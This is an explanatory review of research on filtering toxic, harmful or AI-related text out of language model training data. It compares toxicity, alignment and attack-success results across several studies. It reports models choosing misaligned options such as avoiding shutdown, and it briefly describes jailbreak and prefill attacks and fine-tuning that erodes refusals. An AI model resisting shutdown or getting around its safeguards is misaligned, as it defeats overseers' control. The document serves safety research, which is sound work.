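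| Method applied after pretraining | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RTP, no 4chan | RTP, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

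The 4chan model started out more toxic but was less toxic after each of these methods. The advantage was small with supervised fine-tuning and large with DPO. It was greatest at around 10% to 15% 4chan data and shrank beyond that, so the extra tokens alone probably don't explain it, though a version with the same amount of harmless forum text would have been a useful control.

Strong steering also damaged the 4chan model more than the clean model. The 4chan model's prediction error on ordinary web text (cross-entropy loss) rose from 2.62 to 3.23, while the clean model's rose from 2.60 to 2.88. A fairer comparison is between the weakly steered 4chan model and the strongly steered clean model. Weak steering raised the 4chan model's loss only to 2.65, and the model was still less toxic on ToxiGen.

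Before steering, adding 4chan data hardly changed general capability. With 10% 4chan data, the average over eight standard tests was 51% and MMLU accuracy was 32.1%. Without it, they were 52% and 31.2%. Guessing gives 25% on MMLU, so these models had little capability to lose.

Toxicity is also only one kind of harm, since a polite answer can explain how to make a weapon. Li and colleagues ran a limited test of broader harmlessness by attacking both models with 200 harmful requests. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time on the 4chan model and 46% on the clean one. The difference is 15 requests, which could be due to chance.

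### Filtering decisions in 2023

For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta excluded some sites with a lot of personal information from the pretraining data but did no further filtering. It wanted the model to be more useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech, and to avoid accidentally removing text about some demographic groups, which heavy filtering can do. Meta also expected the chat model to need fewer examples during safety training as a result. It warned that developers should use the base model only after substantial safety training.

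The 4chan results support Meta's reasoning more than its specific decision. A classifier rated about 0.2% of Llama 2's documents as likely to be toxic, while the smallest share of 4chan posts that Li and colleagues added was 5%. Meta reports that models trained on less heavily filtered data needed fewer safety examples, but it gives no controlled comparison.

Filtering for toxicity and filtering for good writing can have opposite effects on capability. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on differently filtered versions of C4, the web text later used as the clean data in the 4chan experiment. Their quality filter kept documents that resembled sources such as Wikipedia and books. Unlike the quality filters for safety data, it judged the writing rather than whether a document taught good behaviour. The last column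 shows the change in average question-answering performance compared with no filter.

| Filter | Data kept | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, light | 91% | +2.5 |
| Quality, medium | 73% | +1.2 |
| Quality, strict | 46% | +0.7 |
| Toxicity, light | 98% | +0.2 |
| Toxicity, medium | 76% | −2.0 |
| Toxicity, strict | 61% | −2.7 |
| Inverse (removes the least toxic text) | 92% | +1.7 |

Longpre and colleagues note that the toxicity filter may have hurt performance simply by removing data. But the quality filter removed at least as much data and still improved performance, so which documents are removed must matter too. In their data, highly toxic documents scored higher for quality than less toxic ones, partly because books contain a lot of profanity and sex. A toxicity filter therefore removes some of the best-written text.

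By contrast, in a smaller experiment in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), removing toxic sentences, about 3% of the total, reduced social bias and slightly hurt performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences hurt performance just as much but reduced bias less, so the toxic sentences in that dataset apparently had no special value for capability.

The toxicity filters made the larger models generate less toxic text, but also made them worse at recognising it. The quality filters increased both toxic generation and the ability to recognise toxic text. These results fit Meta's point about hate speech detection. The experiment included no safety training, so it doesn't test whether unfiltered models are easier to align.

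### Whose text the filters remove

Meta's worry about demographic groups was well founded. The original C4 filter dropped every page containing a word from a list of obscenities. *Data Caricatures* (2025) recounts that this disproportionately removed text in African American Language. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) describes earlier findings that the same list was more likely to remove mentions of marginalised identities, and that GPT-3's quality filter favoured text from wealthier, urban and larger schools.

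Newer filters have similar faults. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) found that filters and safety classifiers flagged mentions of transgender people, women and Central Americans too often. Human raters would have kept 88.5% of the content that a pretraining filter flagged. If that figure is typical, discarding much of what such filters flag brings little benefit to offset the loss of data.

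Developers still filter data before pretraining. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), for example, describes removing sexual and other "not safe for work" content and sensitive personal data. Removing personal data such as addresses is easy to justify even if toxic text turns out to be useful.

### Filtering text about AI

A model might also learn bad behaviour from stories and articles about badly behaved AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* with 6.9-billion-parameter models. They used a list of terms to remove most text about AI, roughly 9% of the pretraining documents, and replaced it with other text. Separately, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the data, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well or badly.

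They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two options, such as accepting or avoiding a shutdown. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned option, before and after identical post-training. The figures after post-training come from a test in which they told the model it was helpful, honest and harmless.

| Pretraining data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 33.5% |
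| AI text removed | 30.9% | 27.7% |
| Unfiltered, good examples added | 9.2% | 9.3% |
| AI text removed, good examples added | 4.2% | 7.3% |
| Unfiltered, bad examples added throughout | 50.8% | 20.9% |
| Unfiltered, bad examples added only in the last stage | 67.2% | 42.3% |

Filtering alone helped, but adding good examples helped far more. With those examples in the data, filtering lowered the final rate by only two points. When the test gave no description of the model's character, the filtered version did slightly worse (15.6% against 13.2%). Tice and colleagues conclude that the small benefit doesn't justify the effort and the risk of losing useful text.

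Capability differences were small. The unfiltered model averaged 49% on seven tests, and the filtered one averaged 48%. With good examples added, the unfiltered model averaged 45% and the filtered one 47%. Each model was trained only once, so some of these gaps may be noise.

The model that saw bad examples throughout pretraining is the closest parallel to the 4chan result. It started out worse than the unfiltered model and ended up better. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the behaviour easier to correct. However, the same kind of documents had the opposite effect when they came late, and the first model's misalignment had already begun to fall before post-training, for reasons they couldn't explain. The effect is therefore too uncertain for developers to rely on.

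The test measures choices in imagined situations, not refusals of harmful requests. Many of the synthetic documents covered the same scenarios as the test questions, but results were similar on questions for which the researchers had written no documents.

### Rewriting harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested how models respond to harmful requests. They scored web documents for safety from 0 (safest) to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of them. After ordinary safety training, all the models gave almost no harmful answers. Differences appeared after the models were fine-tuned further on school mathematics.

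| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after mathematics |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Moderately harmful text rewritten with context | 33.6% |
| Refusals based on the worst text also added | 25.1% |
| Lessons about why the content is harmful also added | 20.0% |

Training only on the safest documents made the model's refusals slightly less durable. Maini and colleagues attribute this to a lack of exposure to unsafe patterns, though the strict filter also removed other useful content. Changing the harmful text brought bigger improvements, which supports rewriting it more than leaving it unchanged. Marking harmful passages with a warning token during pretraining further reduced the rate of harmful responses, to about 8%.

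Strict filtering can work if the developer accepts a large loss of capability. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built an artificial world of drugs and their effects. They treated "drug B leads to heart failure" as useful safety information and "heart failure can be caused by drug B" as help for a poisoner. When they removed only the second form, the model could still infer it from the first, and attacks that supplied the start of its answer succeeded 30.6% of the time. Removing every statement about a dangerous effect brought attack success close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. The model had only 135 million parameters, so the size of the loss may differ in larger models.

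### Components trained on unsafe answers

The experiments so far concern pretraining. Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dialectics of Alignment*, put harmful data to use in fine-tuning. They took unsafe answers from PKU-SafeRLHF and trained a separate small component on each category of harm, such as cybercrime. Each component i is a LoRA correction BᵢAᵢ to the fixed weights W of Mistral 7B. For every token, a router in each layer picks two components and gives them weights g₁ and g₂, so an input x produces

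Wx + g₁B₁A₁x + g₂B₂A₂x.

They trained the router on 800 safe and informative answers from GPT-4. The router can only choose and weight components, so what the components contribute must come from their own training data.

The table compares results for components trained on different data, averaged over four categories of harm. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was safe and, if so, how informative it was on a scale from 1 to 10.

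| Training data for the components | Safe | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| No components (original model) | 16.1% | 5.4 |
| One stock refusal | 99.5% | 5.2 |
| General knowledge | 15.7% | 2.0 |
| None (random weights) | 80.5% | 1.1 |
| 800 safe answers | 73.1% | 7.6 |
| 8,000 safe answers | 88.2% | 8.2 |
| Unsafe answers | 83.5% | 7.5 |

The components trained on unsafe answers produced much more informative responses than those trained only on refusals, and most of their answers were still safe. Hashemzadeh and colleagues argue that the unsafe data supplied knowledge that the router could use safely.

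The comparison with safe answers weakens that explanation. With the same 800 safe answers available, using the unsafe data raised the safety score by about ten points but did not improve informativeness. Using ten times as many safe answers gave better results on both measures. The result for random components is also a reason to be cautious about the safety score, since a useless answer easily counts as safe.

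The knowledge-only comparison is weaker still, because its medical, financial, mental health and cybersecurity data didn't match the harm categories by topic. Hashemzadeh and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that unsafe data is better than harmless data on the same topics. They argue that unsafe data is easier to obtain, since unsafe answers are plentiful and GPT-4 refused about 75% of their requests for safe, informative ones.

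Their full model, with 18 components, refused only 1.9% of harmless requests on an over-refusal test. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 37% to 55%, but they acknowledge some loss on MMLU and school mathematics. The harmful knowledge also stays in the components, so anyone with the weights could bypass the router. The method is therefore much better suited to models that a company runs on its own servers than to open-weight models.

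### When retention should help

Let t be the toxicity of a model after pretraining and s the share of it that later alignment removes. The final toxicity is

t × (1 − s).

Keeping toxic text in the training data makes a model more toxic before alignment, so it helps only if alignment then removes a large enough share of that toxicity. In the 4chan experiment, DPO lowered the clean model's toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts by 5%, from 31.2 to 29.7. The model trained with 4chan data started at 46.1, so DPO had to lower its score by at least 36% to match the clean model, and it lowered it by 72%.

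For s to rise, the harmful text must help the model recognise what it should avoid. This is plausible for insults, because a toxic post is an example of the unwanted output. It is less plausible for dangerous knowledge, because a model can learn from a news article that a request concerns a dangerous pathogen without reading how to culture one. The models in *Deep Ignorance*, trained without such material, had much less to reveal if their refusals failed.

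The later alignment also has to be strong and lasting. If an attacker removes it, the 4chan model is the more toxic of the two. For dangerous capabilities, Rathi and Radford consider filtering the safer option because current safeguards added after pretraining are too weak. The *Safety Pretraining* result is a partial exception, since the unfiltered model stayed slightly safer even after benign fine-tuning had weakened its refusals, but a determined attacker would go further.

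### Why this doesn't defend mislabelled examples

Apart from *Dialectics of Alignment*, these experiments mainly concern filtering pretraining documents by topic or similar content criteria. They don't support keeping safety examples with wrong labels. A toxic post in pretraining shows the model how some people write, and later training can still teach it not to write that way. A preference pair with a harmful chosen answer is part of that later training and works against the correction, so it lowers s.

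*Dialectics of Alignment* includes a test close to this situation. When Hashemzadeh and colleagues trained a single LoRA component to imitate a pool of safe and unsafe answers, only 9.5% of its answers were safe, compared with 16.1% for the original model. Unsafe answers helped only when the researchers kept them separate from the safe ones, which required knowing which were which. Ordinary preference training also uses harmful answers, as rejected responses. To use them in either way, a developer with a mislabelled dataset would first have to find them, which is most of the work of filtering.
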